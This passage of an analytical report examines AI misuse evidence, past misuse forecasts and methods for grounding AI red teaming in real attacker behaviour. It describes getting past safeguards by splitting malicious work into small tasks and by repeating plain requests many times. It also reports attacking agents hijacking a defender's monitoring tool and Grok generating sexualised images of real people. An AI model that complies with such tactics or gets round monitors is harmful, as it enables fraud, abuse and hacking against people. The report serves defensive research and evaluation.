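For the hackers in the table, this gives 10 ÷ (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 100. If the company had detected only 5% of them, the same ten published cases would imply 1,000 hackers. Companies don't publish all three shares, and they can't know how many malicious users they miss.

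Anthropic says that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. In an earlier report, Anthropic (2025) says its threat intelligence team investigates sophisticated cases. Two of the five long hacking accounts in the September 2026 report concern espionage. By contrast, *Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2025* (Strazdina, 2025) attributes 4% of cyberattacks with known motives to espionage and more than 52% to extortion and ransomware. Those figures cover attacks with and without AI, but they suggest how much notable cases can differ from everyday crime.

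Detection software may catch careless attackers more easily than sophisticated ones, even if a company later publishes the sophisticated cases it finds. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of surveillance malware, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the developer divided the work into smaller tasks. Anthropic notes in its discussion of biology that people who state a harmful purpose are often unsophisticated, because more capable people conceal it.

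Reported misuse can also change because detection has changed. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. OpenAI's estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it also depends on detection. If OpenAI recognised only half of the scammers' use, a measured ratio of three would mean a true ratio of 1.5.

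Companies have a commercial interest in publishing misuse reports, which can show that they are vigilant and, when a case is dramatic, make their models look powerful. But Anthropic also admitted in several cases that its safeguards had failed, which is embarrassing for a company. Companies' commercial interests make independent checks important, but they don't show that the cases are false.

Developers have no record of how people use their open-weight models. Claude helped build the Malian surveillance platform, but the platform then ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account did not shut it down. Investigators may still find traces of AI use, as Google did in the criminals' script, but a translated scam message is unlikely to contain any.

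OpenAI saw part of one operation that had moved to other tools. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused, but the campaign apparently went ahead without it, as part of a wider programme that used locally run Chinese models. The posts OpenAI could find drew almost no attention. OpenAI learned of the launch because the same user returned about two weeks later and asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on the campaign.

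## Earlier predictions of AI misuse and what happened

Analysts predicted AI misuse years before companies had much of it to report. Some of these predictions are now old enough to compare with what happened, which tests how well people imagine malicious users. An analyst may be wrong about who misuses a system, how, how often, or when the misuse starts.

### The 2018 report and its scenarios

In February 2017, AI researchers met experts on drones, weapons and counterterrorism in Oxford to discuss how people might use AI to do harm. A year later, in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) listed 19 kinds of misuse that were already possible or might become so within five years. They knew of no documented attack that had used AI, but they cited a survey in which 62% of respondents at the Black Hat security conference expected such an attack within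 12 months.

Several of their expectations came true, though some of the cases came to light years after the five-year period ended in February 2023.

| Expected misuse | What happened by late 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers no longer need to speak their victims' language | Scam networks translated messages with ChatGPT | None |
| Chatbots win victims' trust in long conversations | AI characters on fake dating apps talked to at least 25,000 people | Timing |
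| Attackers automate the search for software flaws | Anthropic and Google reported cases in 2026 | Timing |
| Governments watch citizens with AI | A consultant built software to monitor about 25 million SIM cards in Mali | None |
| A cleaning robot carries a bomb to a government minister | No known case | Method or timing |

These predictions are hard to grade because Brundage and colleagues gave no probabilities and wrote that their scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts". With such a list, a reader can count the misuses that occur as successes without counting the others as failures.

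The stories illustrating the list tend to feature ingenious attackers. In one, an AI system works out from a security administrator's online profile that she loves model trains. The attackers then email her a train set brochure containing malware made specially for her, and steal her password. By contrast, the attacker behind the FortiGate break-ins just tried weak passwords.

But Brundage and colleagues also expected criminals to automate dull work, such as processing payments and talking to ransomware victims. They may have chosen vivid stories because they were writing for policymakers, so the stories don't prove they thought most attackers were ingenious.

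### Experts rank future crimes

In February 2019, University College London brought together 31 people from universities, companies, police forces and government to rank about 20 crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. Working in six groups, they rated each crime on the harm it would do, the criminal's profit, how achievable it was, and how hard it would be to stop. Profit included non-financial aims such as spreading terror. The organisers then combined the ratings:

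severity = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of stopping) and (harm + profit)

A rating of 0 was average. If a crime scores 2 for achievability, 1 for difficulty of stopping, and −1 each for harm and profit, the first two scores add up to 3 and the last two to −2. Its severity is the smaller sum, −2, so it ranks low even though it is easy to commit and hard to stop. The formula leaves out how many people would want to commit the crime.

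The participants were most worried about criminals impersonating people with fake audio or video. Fraudsters have since done this, including the romance scammer who answered messages in a cloned voice. The participants also ranked terrorist attacks using driverless cars highly. There is no known example of this so far, although the 15-year forecast period doesn't end until 2034.

The participants ranked forged art and music last. They pictured a forger trying to pass off AI work as somebody else's, and thought galleries and auction houses would be hard to fool. But they had misjudged the method. Streaming fraudsters later found an easier way to make money from AI music by having bots play it, which didn't require fooling any human listeners.

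News reports also influenced the ranking. During the workshop, newspapers reported that OpenAI was withholding a new text generator, GPT-2, because it might be too dangerous. The organisers cited the story as a sign that AI-written fake news was achievable, and acknowledged that current events had shaped the discussion. So when two groups of experts worry about the same crime, it may be because they read the same headlines. Inviting police officers did not remove this source of error, which is different from projection.

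### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and mass-produce abusive social media posts. It published the smallest version in February 2019 and held back the larger ones. OpenAI released all four versions over nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) reports that OpenAI had found "minimal evidence of misuse so far" when it decided to publish the two largest.

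Something close to the feared misuse happened seven years later. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false news stories. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the researcher Darren Linvill as saying that the writing was convincing enough for real news outlets to publish it. OpenAI had correctly predicted who would misuse the technology and how, but had expected it far too soon. The scale was also modest, since a few human writers could have produced 100 stories.

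OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) compares the misuse the company had expected with what it found after it began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020. Its first author, Miles Brundage, was also first author on the 2018 report. OpenAI had designed its rules and detection mainly to stop misleading political content and malware. It caught hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3, but for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. It had failed to anticipate some of these uses and had underestimated how common others would be.

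OpenAI didn't publish counts, so outsiders can't tell how large its error was. Detection tools designed to catch propaganda should find it more easily than medical spam, so it is less likely that the spam stood out only because of where OpenAI was looking. But OpenAI began with a small group of users and reviewed their planned uses of the model, which may have kept propagandists away.

OpenAI had also limited the length of GPT-3's answers, because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study found that the limit had little effect on rule-breaking, and OpenAI came to believe that short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater risk. It had relied on what real propagandists did and may still have expected the wrong method, which suggests that people's behavior before they have a tool may be a poor guide to how they will use it.

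OpenAI's prediction about malware might have seemed exaggerated in 2022, but it was mostly early. About two-thirds of the hacking accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had been used to work on malware.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 and 2026 elections

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and said that AI was making them worse. Many news outlets gave similar warnings about that year's elections.

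In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan check these warnings against every case of political AI use that WIRED recorded in 2024 elections around the world. In 39 of the 78 cases, nobody intended to deceive. For example, one candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. Four of the deceptive cases were financial scams that used fake videos of politicians, and Kapoor and Narayanan treated these scams as a separate problem.

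They estimated that each deceptive fake would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI. They also cite a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes", such as misleadingly edited videos, were seven times as common as AI-made content in misinformation about the US election.

WIRED's list was probably incomplete, and a German Marshall Fund list had 133 entries. Kapoor and Narayanan were also evaluating their own forecast that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation. But even if both lists missed most cases, the numbers would still be small for a year in which so many countries voted.

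In the best-known American case, New Hampshire voters received a phone call that used a copy of President Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in the primary. According to the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1.

American campaigns used AI much more in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, looks for adverts made or altered with AI and adds up the estimated spending on them.

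| Period | AI adverts found | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 election cycle | – | $50,000 |
| 2026, to May | 33 | About $20 million |
| 2026, to early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| 2026, to 11 October | 220 | $137 million |

The figure for 2024 comes from Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), the May and September figures from Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and the October figures from Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026). All the totals are probably too low, because AI is hard to detect and no federal law requires campaigns to disclose its use. In September, 69% of the adverts found had no AI disclaimer.

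The October total averages more than $600,000 per advert, most of which presumably paid for showing the advert rather than making it. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued that AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce but not to distribute. The campaigns and outside groups behind the 2026 adverts could afford to distribute them. In Texas, Republican candidate Ken Paxton's campaign showed his opponent, James Talarico, defacing a Bible with a crayon. A threat model based on an anonymous forger would not have covered a well-funded candidate acting in public.

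The growth also depended on what campaigns considered acceptable. PolitiFact reports that a November 2025 study found campaigns avoided generative AI because they feared criticism from the press and the public. It also quotes a policy analyst who thinks the Trump administration's frequent use of AI images made the practice seem normal. A red team could not have learned about these attitudes by testing an image generator.

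Even at this scale, AI-generated political adverts seem to have changed few votes. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Talarico won although he was one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes. He might still have won by more without them. Experts interviewed for CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) think the damage may be deeper divisions and lost trust.

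In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the law professor Nate Persily argues that the main danger is people dismissing real recordings as fake, rather than believing fake ones. Brundage and colleagues had mentioned this possibility in 2018. Counting deepfakes would not measure this danger, because a politician can call a real video fake without making a deepfake.

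### Sexual images of real people

In late 2017, while Brundage and colleagues were writing their report, Reddit users began sharing pornographic videos with other people's faces added. The report describes this in one paragraph, mainly as an early sign that people would no longer be able to trust video. Its definition of malicious use includes harm to individuals, but making sexual images isn't among the 19 kinds of misuse it lists. Brundage and colleagues knew this harm had already started but didn't treat it as a major threat in itself.

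The experts at the London workshop had no separate category for it either. They ranked AI-assisted stalking low because each offence targets one person and they saw no way to commit it at scale. But an offence that targets one person can still become widespread if thousands of people commit it.

By 2023, sellers on cybercrime forums were offering fake nude pictures. In early 2026, Grok let ordinary users make sexualised pictures of real people without a jailbreak or a criminal seller. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok that January. Many of the people who made these pictures would never have looked for a crime forum, so analysts who expected criminals or foreign agents misjudged both who would misuse AI and on what scale.

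Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about elections helps explain why AI made a larger difference to fake sexual images. A few hundred dollars for an edited video is trivial for a political campaign, but would put off most people who want a fake nude picture of a classmate. Distribution is also less of an obstacle, because a sexual image can do serious harm even if only the victim's friends see it, while a political fake has to reach many voters to affect an election.

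Projection could explain why analysts underrated this abuse. People who would never make such a picture may underestimate how many others would, just as the students who refused to wear a sandwich board underestimated how many would agree. Alternatively, national security analysts may have overlooked it because they were looking for threats to states and elections. Nobody asked them, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

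Kapoor and Narayanan call these images a real danger but leave them out of their study of misinformation. *Don't Panic Yet*, a Knight Institute review of the evidence on generative AI and elections, argues that worrying about elections can distract people from other harms.

### AI-assisted hacking

AI-assisted hacking came early by some predictions and late by others. The Black Hat respondents expected attacks within a year, but Anthropic did not report the first espionage campaign run largely by AI until November 2025. The London workshop gave cyberattacks that learn from experience a middling rank, partly because participants weren't sure they were achievable.

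Someone who relied on cybercrime forums at the end of 2025 to predict AI misuse would have underestimated it. Hughes and colleagues had found no credible account there of anyone discovering a new vulnerability with a language model, but within months the activist who attacked European political parties had exploited a new vulnerability in WordPress with Claude's help. The forum evidence accurately described what members discussed in 2025, but it was a poor guide to 2026 because the models were improving so quickly.

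Predictions based on what offenders already do can also be wrong. It was too early in 2018 to expect brilliant AI-assisted hackers, but an analyst who still dismissed them in 2025 would soon be wrong.

### Prevented, undetected or late

A prediction can seem wrong because people acted on it. If analysts warn of an attack and a company builds a defence that works, the attack never happens and the warning looks exaggerated. Suppose *p* is the chance of an attack without a defence, and the defence reduces that chance by a share *e*:

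chance of an attack = *p* × (1 − *e*)

If analysts correctly put the chance of an attack without a defence at 80%, and the defence removes three-quarters of that risk, the chance falls to 20%. There will then probably be no attack, even though the analysts were right. But anyone could excuse a failed prediction this way, so a claim that the defence prevented an attack needs evidence, such as blocked attempts or what happened in a similar case without the defence.

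OpenAI's caution can explain only part of the lack of GPT-2 misuse, because anyone could download the full model after nine months. Holding a model back can also fail within days. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on its own servers, but somebody leaked the model 12 days later.

Punishment may have deterred people from copying the Biden call in New Hampshire. The political consultant who ordered it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the trick during the 2024 campaign. By contrast, as Solender reports, only four states prohibit certain deepfakes in political adverts, and campaigns used them heavily in 2026. This fits the idea that the law deterred people, but other campaigns may have thought the call was useless.

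OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) reports that the company disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks in roughly the first nine months of that year. These cases show that people tried to misuse its models, but they are weaker evidence that the bans protected voters, because most propaganda operations that OpenAI has described had few readers anyway.

The Grok episode is better evidence that safeguards prevent misuse. Image generators from other large companies generally refused to undress real people, and when Grok, which was widely used, complied, huge numbers of people used it for this. The demand had apparently existed all along, and safeguards on other generators had blocked some of it. If Grok had also refused, someone might now cite the warnings about sexual images as another false alarm.

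Harm may also go undetected. If *p* is the chance that it occurred and *d* is the chance that someone would have noticed, Bayes's rule gives

chance that it occurred, given that nobody noticed = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose a predicted misuse had a 50% chance of happening, and no case has been recorded. If the misuse was a fake video watched by millions of voters, the chance of detecting it might be 90%, so the chance that it happened unnoticed falls to 9%. If it was a fraudster using a chatbot to polish his emails, the chance of detecting it might be only 10%, and the chance that it happened unnoticed is still 47%. The lack of recorded cases is therefore good evidence against a deepfake that swung an election, but almost no evidence against polished scam emails.

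The third possibility is that the harm came later than predicted, as it did with AI-written news stories and election adverts. A forecaster can be right about a harm but wrong about its timing. In 2019, a correct prediction about 2026 would not have been much help to a company deciding what to test that year, but it might have been useful to a government drafting a law that would take several years to pass.

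### What a fair scoring would need

A prediction can be scored fairly only if it could turn out false. Almost any deepfake would confirm "AI will threaten the election," so that prediction fails the test. A forecaster could instead have given a 30% chance that AI-made fakes would outnumber cheap fakes in the News Literacy Project's count for 2024. The count included seven cheap fakes for every AI-made one, so this did not happen.

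The forecast should also name the actor, the method and the date, so that a scorer can grade each separately. Otherwise the Iranian news stories could count as either a complete success or a complete failure for the 2019 warning. Where a defence is possible, the forecaster should give one probability with it and another without it, so that the scorer can check the one that applies.

Scorers also need to select predictions without regard to how they turned out. People remember the warning about GPT-2 partly because it became a joke, and they may have forgotten duller predictions that were right. A fair sample would include every prediction that a group of analysts published in a given period.

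Checking only whether predictions came true misses harms that nobody predicted. Someone who checked only the 19 items in the 2018 report would miss sexual images. Finding such omissions also requires starting from records of harm, such as police reports, fraud losses and calls to victims' helplines, and looking for earlier predictions of each harm.

Analysts should also have to do better than the simple forecast that offenders will use AI to do more of what they already do. That forecast would have been right about translated scams and medical spam, and probably about fake nude pictures, which people made with photo-editing software long before AI. It would have missed thieves hijacking a company's own AI tool, as they did at Binance, but Brundage and colleagues warned in 2018 that attackers would exploit weaknesses in their victims' AI systems.

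## Ways to base AI red teaming on recorded attacker behaviour

Many of the failed predictions were right about the harm but wrong about the method or the date. Red teams can guess less if they start from records of what attackers did. Sinha and colleagues recommend that AI red teams build profiles of attackers from threat intelligence and system logs, update them often, and closely follow an explicit threat model. Security teams outside AI have worked this way for years, and banks have the most formal rules for it.

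### Intelligence-led tests of banks

UK regulators have used a testing scheme called CBEST since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*. Testers attack a bank's working systems with methods copied from real attackers. In May 2018, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks published a similar framework, which the ECB's *TIBER-EU* describes. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes such tests compulsory for the most important financial firms. The large banks that the ECB supervises need one at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

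The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the procedure. The bank first lists the functions it most needs to protect, such as payments. An outside company, the threat intelligence provider, then spends about four weeks finding out who might attack the bank and which weaknesses they could see. It proposes attack scenarios with different attackers and methods. The head of a small control team inside the bank picks at least three scenarios, and the testers turn these into a plan.

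The testers then attack for at least 12 weeks. The bank's security staff don't know about the test, because people who expect an attack are more alert than usual. The testers try to reach "flags", which are agreed targets inside the bank's systems. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a connection to the internal network. Afterwards the testers and the security staff replay the attack together and discuss what else could have happened.

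Real attackers may prepare for months and can ignore the law, as the ECB (2025) points out in the TIBER-EU framework. Leg-ups help testers make up for these advantages. Testers can't buy stolen passwords, for example, so the control team may give them the access a criminal would have bought. An AI company could similarly give its red teamers a supply of accounts in different names. The activist who attacked European political parties got a similar advantage from stolen API keys.

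The EU rules also require the people who describe the attacker to work separately from the people who play the attacker, in different teams if one company supplies both. This is a sensible precaution against projection, because a tester who enjoys a certain method can't write the scenario that calls for it. But it is incomplete, because testers advise on which scenarios are feasible, and they may judge an unfamiliar method less feasible than one they use every week.

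The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) reviews 13 tests. The most common attackers in the scenarios were highly capable state hackers, organised criminals and malicious insiders. But testers often exploited basic security gaps, including weak passwords, unpatched software, passwords kept in spreadsheets, and helpdesks that barely checked who was calling. A real state hacker would probably also exploit a weak password before trying anything more sophisticated, so for a bank with such gaps, it may not matter much which attacker the scenario describes.

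Intelligence-led scenarios may not be typical. CBEST, for example, calls for plausible and severe attackers, so its results don't show how often ordinary fraudsters succeed.

The regulators consider CBEST highly effective, but their review has no comparison group of untested banks. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports that the UK's most critical financial institutions still struggle with the basics despite these tests. That is weak evidence against CBEST, because the tests are meant to find such gaps, and there might be more without them. A more informative evaluation would compare the scenarios written for each bank with the attacks it suffered over the next few years.

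An AI company could follow much of this procedure. Its investigators would use the accounts they had banned to describe a group of fraudsters, and a separate team would play that group. In the fake supplier case, the flag could be getting a colleague who plays the bookkeeper to approve a payment, rather than getting the chatbot to write an email it should have refused to write. The first step is the hardest to copy because a bank knows which of its functions matter most, whereas the victims of chatbot misuse are mostly outside the AI company. The investigators would therefore have to choose which crimes to study as well as which criminals.

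### Emulation plans from ATT&CK and ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that hackers have used in real attacks. ATT&CK groups the techniques by purpose, such as stealing passwords or moving between computers. MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Plans* combine the catalogue with public threat reports so that a red team can imitate a particular group of hackers. A plan usually starts by summarising whom the group attacks and why, then lists the group's steps in order, with the commands for each. The red team runs the commands, and the defenders check which ones their security tools detected.

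Some practitioners favour such plans because red teamers project their own habits onto attackers. The security company Northwave argues, in *Why Combining Adversary Emulation with Red Team Simulations is the Next Step* (2025), that red teamers who play a specific group still rely on familiar tools and instincts, so the client gets the attacker "as seen through the eyes of a red team operator". Northwave recommends also replaying the group's own malware and sequences of commands, while keeping human red teamers because they can improvise. It reports that its red team beat a client's defences while playing APT28, a Russian state hacking group. Replaying an APT28 malware chain then exposed further gaps within hours. This evidence comes from one unnamed client of a company that sells both services.

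The records are often too thin to support a complete plan. *The Procedural Semantics Gap in Structured CTI* (2025) examined whether ATT&CK contains enough detail to reproduce an attack with several stages. Only 35.6% of its techniques appeared in any recorded campaign, and the campaign records held fragments of behaviour rather than sequences that a plan could reuse. Whoever writes a plan has to fill in the missing steps, probably with what a competent red teamer would do, which can reintroduce projection.

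Language models can also write the plans. *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) compared four of them and scored how well each plan matched the intelligence behind it. The score, called F1, combines precision, the share of the plan that comes from the source, with recall, the share of the source that the plan covers:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

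Suppose a threat report describes 20 techniques, and a model writes a plan with 30, of which 15 are in the report. Precision is 15 ÷ 30, or 50%, and recall is 15 ÷ 20, or 75%, so F1 is 60%. The best model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an F1 of 60.5%. About 84% of the steps in its plans ran successfully, after the software repaired some that had failed at first. A plan can therefore run successfully and still differ a good deal from what the attackers did. Newer models may well do better.

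For attacks on AI systems, MITRE has a separate catalogue called ATLAS. In September 2025 it contained 66 techniques and 33 case studies. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), each technique now has one of three labels for the evidence behind it:

| Label | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Feasible | It worked in research |
| Demonstrated | It worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic AI system |
| Realized | An attacker used it in a real incident |

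These labels let a red team see whether it is testing something criminals have done or something researchers have shown to be possible. They don't show how common a technique is, because one incident is enough for the label "realized", and a technique that nobody has caught criminals using keeps a lower label. Cunningham (2026) reports that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has written early software for emulating ATLAS attacks and plans to connect it to Caldera, MITRE's program for automated emulation.

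Counts of real attacks would help red teamers estimate how often attackers use each technique. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense publishes data on how often security companies saw each ATT&CK technique, but warns that data from vendors are biased. BC Security's *Survivorship Bias in Threat Emulation* makes a similar point with the story of warplanes that returned with bullet holes. Engineers who add armour where they see holes overlook the planes that were hit elsewhere and crashed. Threat reports likewise omit attackers who weren't caught, and so do AI companies' misuse reports.

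### AI agents told to imitate a group

A company might prefer to give an AI agent a profile of the attacker and let it improvise. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested how faithfully agents imitate attackers this way. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 played five state hacking groups from Russia, China and North Korea. Each agent received instructions based on its group's ATT&CK page and had about five and a half hours to attack a practice network while another AI agent defended it. Half of the 20 attacks were on a company network and half on a military one with stronger internal barriers.

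On the company network, the agents took over 2 to 12 computers in every attack. Between 55% and 80% of the techniques they used appeared in the official profile of the group they were imitating. On the military network, the defence held almost everywhere, and the agents used only 4% to 8% of the relevant techniques in the profiles.

The figure of 55% to 80% measures precision, so it doesn't count methods the agents left out. None of them got in with a targeted email, used custom malware or encrypted the traffic to its own servers, although the real groups are known for such methods. In all 20 attacks, the agents began by scanning the network, listing its services and guessing passwords. In eight of the ten attacks on the company network, they hijacked the defender's monitoring tool, a method that appears in no group's profile.

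Balassone and colleagues argue that the agents matched the profiles closely enough for an investigator to mistake them for the real groups. They also call the agents' behaviour "too generic" to tell one group from another. Both claims can be true because the profiles share many common techniques, so almost any competent attacker would match a good part of each. A researcher could test how much the instructions contributed by scoring each agent against the other four groups' profiles and by running an agent with no group assigned.

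All the main experiments used the same attacking model and software framework. In a preliminary test with different software, two of the five groups' profiles produced similar precision.

Red teaming with AI agents can still misrepresent real attackers, because habits that come from a model's training and tools replace the red teamer's own. But criminals and state hackers now use such agents too. For hackers who rely on AI, an agent's generic methods could be a closer match than an attacker profile from before 2026.

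Which group the agent imitated also had little effect on who won. Balassone and colleagues attribute the outcome mainly to the network's layout, and then to whether the defender had changed the default passwords before the attack. A company that only wanted to know whether its network could withstand an attack could have learned that from an agent imitating any of the five groups.

LLM agents may also be unreliable at imitating individual people. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) cites research in which agents closely resembled particular people, but only after two-hour interviews with them. Agents given less background drifted from the people they were imitating. Simulated populations matched the average opinions of real ones, but their opinions varied much less. A red team that simulated a thousand fraudsters might therefore see similar behaviour from all of them and miss the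 few real fraudsters who do something unusual.

### Crime scripts, former offenders and role play

An emulation plan mostly covers what happens on computers, but a fraud may also involve phone calls, borrowed bank accounts and staff such as a bookkeeper. A red team can cover these with a test based on a crime script. The team would use the records of several closed cases to list each step from preparation to getting away with the money. MITRE's Fight Fraud Framework could supply a common vocabulary. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* describes it as a model of fraudsters' tactics and techniques, so it resembles ATT&CK in purpose.

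The red team would then turn every step into a task and have people with about the same skill as the offender attempt it with and without the chatbot. Each task starts from the output of the previous one, so even an excellent email fails if the testers can't answer the bookkeeper's questions. The red team then compares how many attempts got the money with and without the chatbot. This gives an uplift ratio for the whole crime, which reflects the harm better than a ratio for writing emails.

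The posts on Dread give some reason to expect a difference between steps. But a script records how a crime worked before the new tool, and offenders may find a different route, as streaming fraudsters did with AI music. Testers should therefore be free to skip or replace steps, and the red team should note when they do.

Former offenders can correct a script, but the burglary experiments suggest that what they do is better evidence than what they say. A company could give former fraudsters a choice of chatbots and a harmless version of their old task, record the session, then play it back and ask them to explain what they did. It would need several people for each type of crime, since one fraudster's habits may be unusual. It should also pay them a fixed fee, because paying for each jailbreak would give them a reason to look for jailbreaks they would never have used.

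Offenders' experience may be out of date. Someone who went to prison in 2022 never used a modern chatbot for fraud and can only guess how it would have changed the work. They probably know more about moving stolen money, which has changed less. The ECB's framework allows intelligence from human sources, but a bank's testers normally use that intelligence to learn about current threats. A company with no recent offenders to ask could still learn from the victims and investigators of recent cases.

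Role play worked well for predicting the outcomes of real conflicts, and it can fill in how the offender responds to resistance. For the supplier fraud, one person would play the fraudster, another the bookkeeper, and a third the AI company's reviewer, who can close accounts. Each would receive only the information that the real person would have. An observer would record what the fraudster does after each refusal, awkward question or closed account, and several groups would repeat the exercise to show which choices are common.

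The EU's rules for banks list "war gaming" as one way testers and defenders can work together, and recommend it for testing strategic decisions. The rules allow such cooperation during the main attack only as a last resort, because it ends the test's secrecy. An AI company doesn't have that problem if everyone involved knows it is an exercise. It could first try war gaming on closed fraud cases unknown to the players, and check whether the players' choices match what the real fraudsters did.

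### Budgets of time, money and skill

A budget limits the red team to the effort and resources available to the attacker. Investigators would check the records for how often fraudsters rephrase a refused request, how many hours and how much money they spend, and which other tools they have. The red team then stops at those limits, even if it is close to a breakthrough. Zhang's six attributes are a partial checklist.

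A company can easily limit its testers' money and time, but not their skill. The EU rules require the leader of an outside testing team to have at least five years' experience, which suits a bank that expects state hackers. People with that experience can't reliably pretend to be beginners, because experts are poor judges of what beginners find hard. To imitate a low-skill attacker, the company needs testers with low skill.

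The number of attempts matters as much as the hours. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how quickly repetition changes a result. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in *K* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

| Attempts at a 1% chance each | Chance of at least one success |
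|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 3% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 392 | 98% |

In a published comparison of two jailbreaks, the inventors of one reported a success rate of 89% for their own and 31% for the competing jailbreak. But they had picked the best of 392 responses for their own method and used a single response for the other, so the figures can't show which jailbreak is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to an older model, Llama 2, and repeated each one 50 times at a setting that makes the answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best sophisticated jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different graders, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, and users of an ordinary chatbot usually can't change the randomness setting. Still, an attacker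 who repeats a plain request, by hand or with a simple program, may succeed nearly as often as one who writes a clever prompt. A red team could miss this if it assumes that attackers with crude methods also give up early.

Red teams can also use budgets to estimate the effect of account rules. If a company closes an account after 20 failed attempts, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt succeeds 18% of the time instead of 98%. The benefit is smaller if new accounts are cheap, so the budget should include their price.

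### Predictions recorded before release

A red team can test its picture of attackers by writing down predictions before a release. Each prediction would name a type of user, a method, a time period and a probability. The company would give the list to an outsider for safekeeping, and six months later someone who didn't help write it would compare it with the records of misuse.

The Brier score is a common way to grade such predictions. It squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and averages the results:

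Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose a red team gives a 70% chance that most of the fraud accounts banned in the first six months will have used a jailbreak, while an analyst who expects fraudsters to make ordinary requests gives a 20% chance. If most of the accounts did not use one, the red team scores 0.49 and the analyst 0.04. One prediction proves little, but after fifty a company could tell whether its red team predicts better than a simple forecast that offenders will keep doing what they already do.

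The company can also use the direction of the errors to adjust its next test. If red teamers regularly expect more attempts per fraudster than the records show, the company can allow fewer attempts.

Grading a red team against banned accounts can miss abuse that both the team and the detection software overlook. A company could also check a random sample of all its accounts, including those that look innocent. If one account in a thousand belongs to a fraudster, reviewers would have to examine 5,000 accounts to find about five fraudsters, and they would read many private conversations. Reports from victims and banks could provide a further check without that intrusion.

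### The probabilistic threat model

These methods produce separate results for separate attackers, so a developer comparing two systems has to decide how much weight to give each result. Chouldechova and colleagues propose that red teams state this in advance in a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts. The success criteria define exactly which answers would be harmful. The goal distribution describes which harmful things people ask for, and how often. The conditions cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints. A test's success rate then estimates how often attacks would succeed under that model, and comparing two rates makes sense only if they estimate the same thing.

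An invented example shows how much the mix of attackers matters. A developer has two versions of a chatbot, and a red team has tested both against low-effort users and experts.

| Attempts that succeed | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-effort | 1% | 4% |
| Expert | 40% | 10% |

If the developer employs only experts as testers, B looks four times as safe. Now suppose that records show 98% of real attempts to be low-effort and 2% to be expert. The overall success rates are

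System A: 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 40% = 1.78%

System B: 0.98 × 4% + 0.02 × 10% = 4.12%

System A now lets through fewer than half as many attacks. It stays ahead until experts make about 9% of all attempts.

This calculation treats every success as equally harmful. Suppose instead that an expert's success does *h* times as much harm as a low-effort one. In every 100 attempts, A allows 0.98 + 0.8*h* units of harm and B allows 3.92 + 0.2*h*. The two are equal when *h* is 4.9, and B is the better choice again when *h* is higher.

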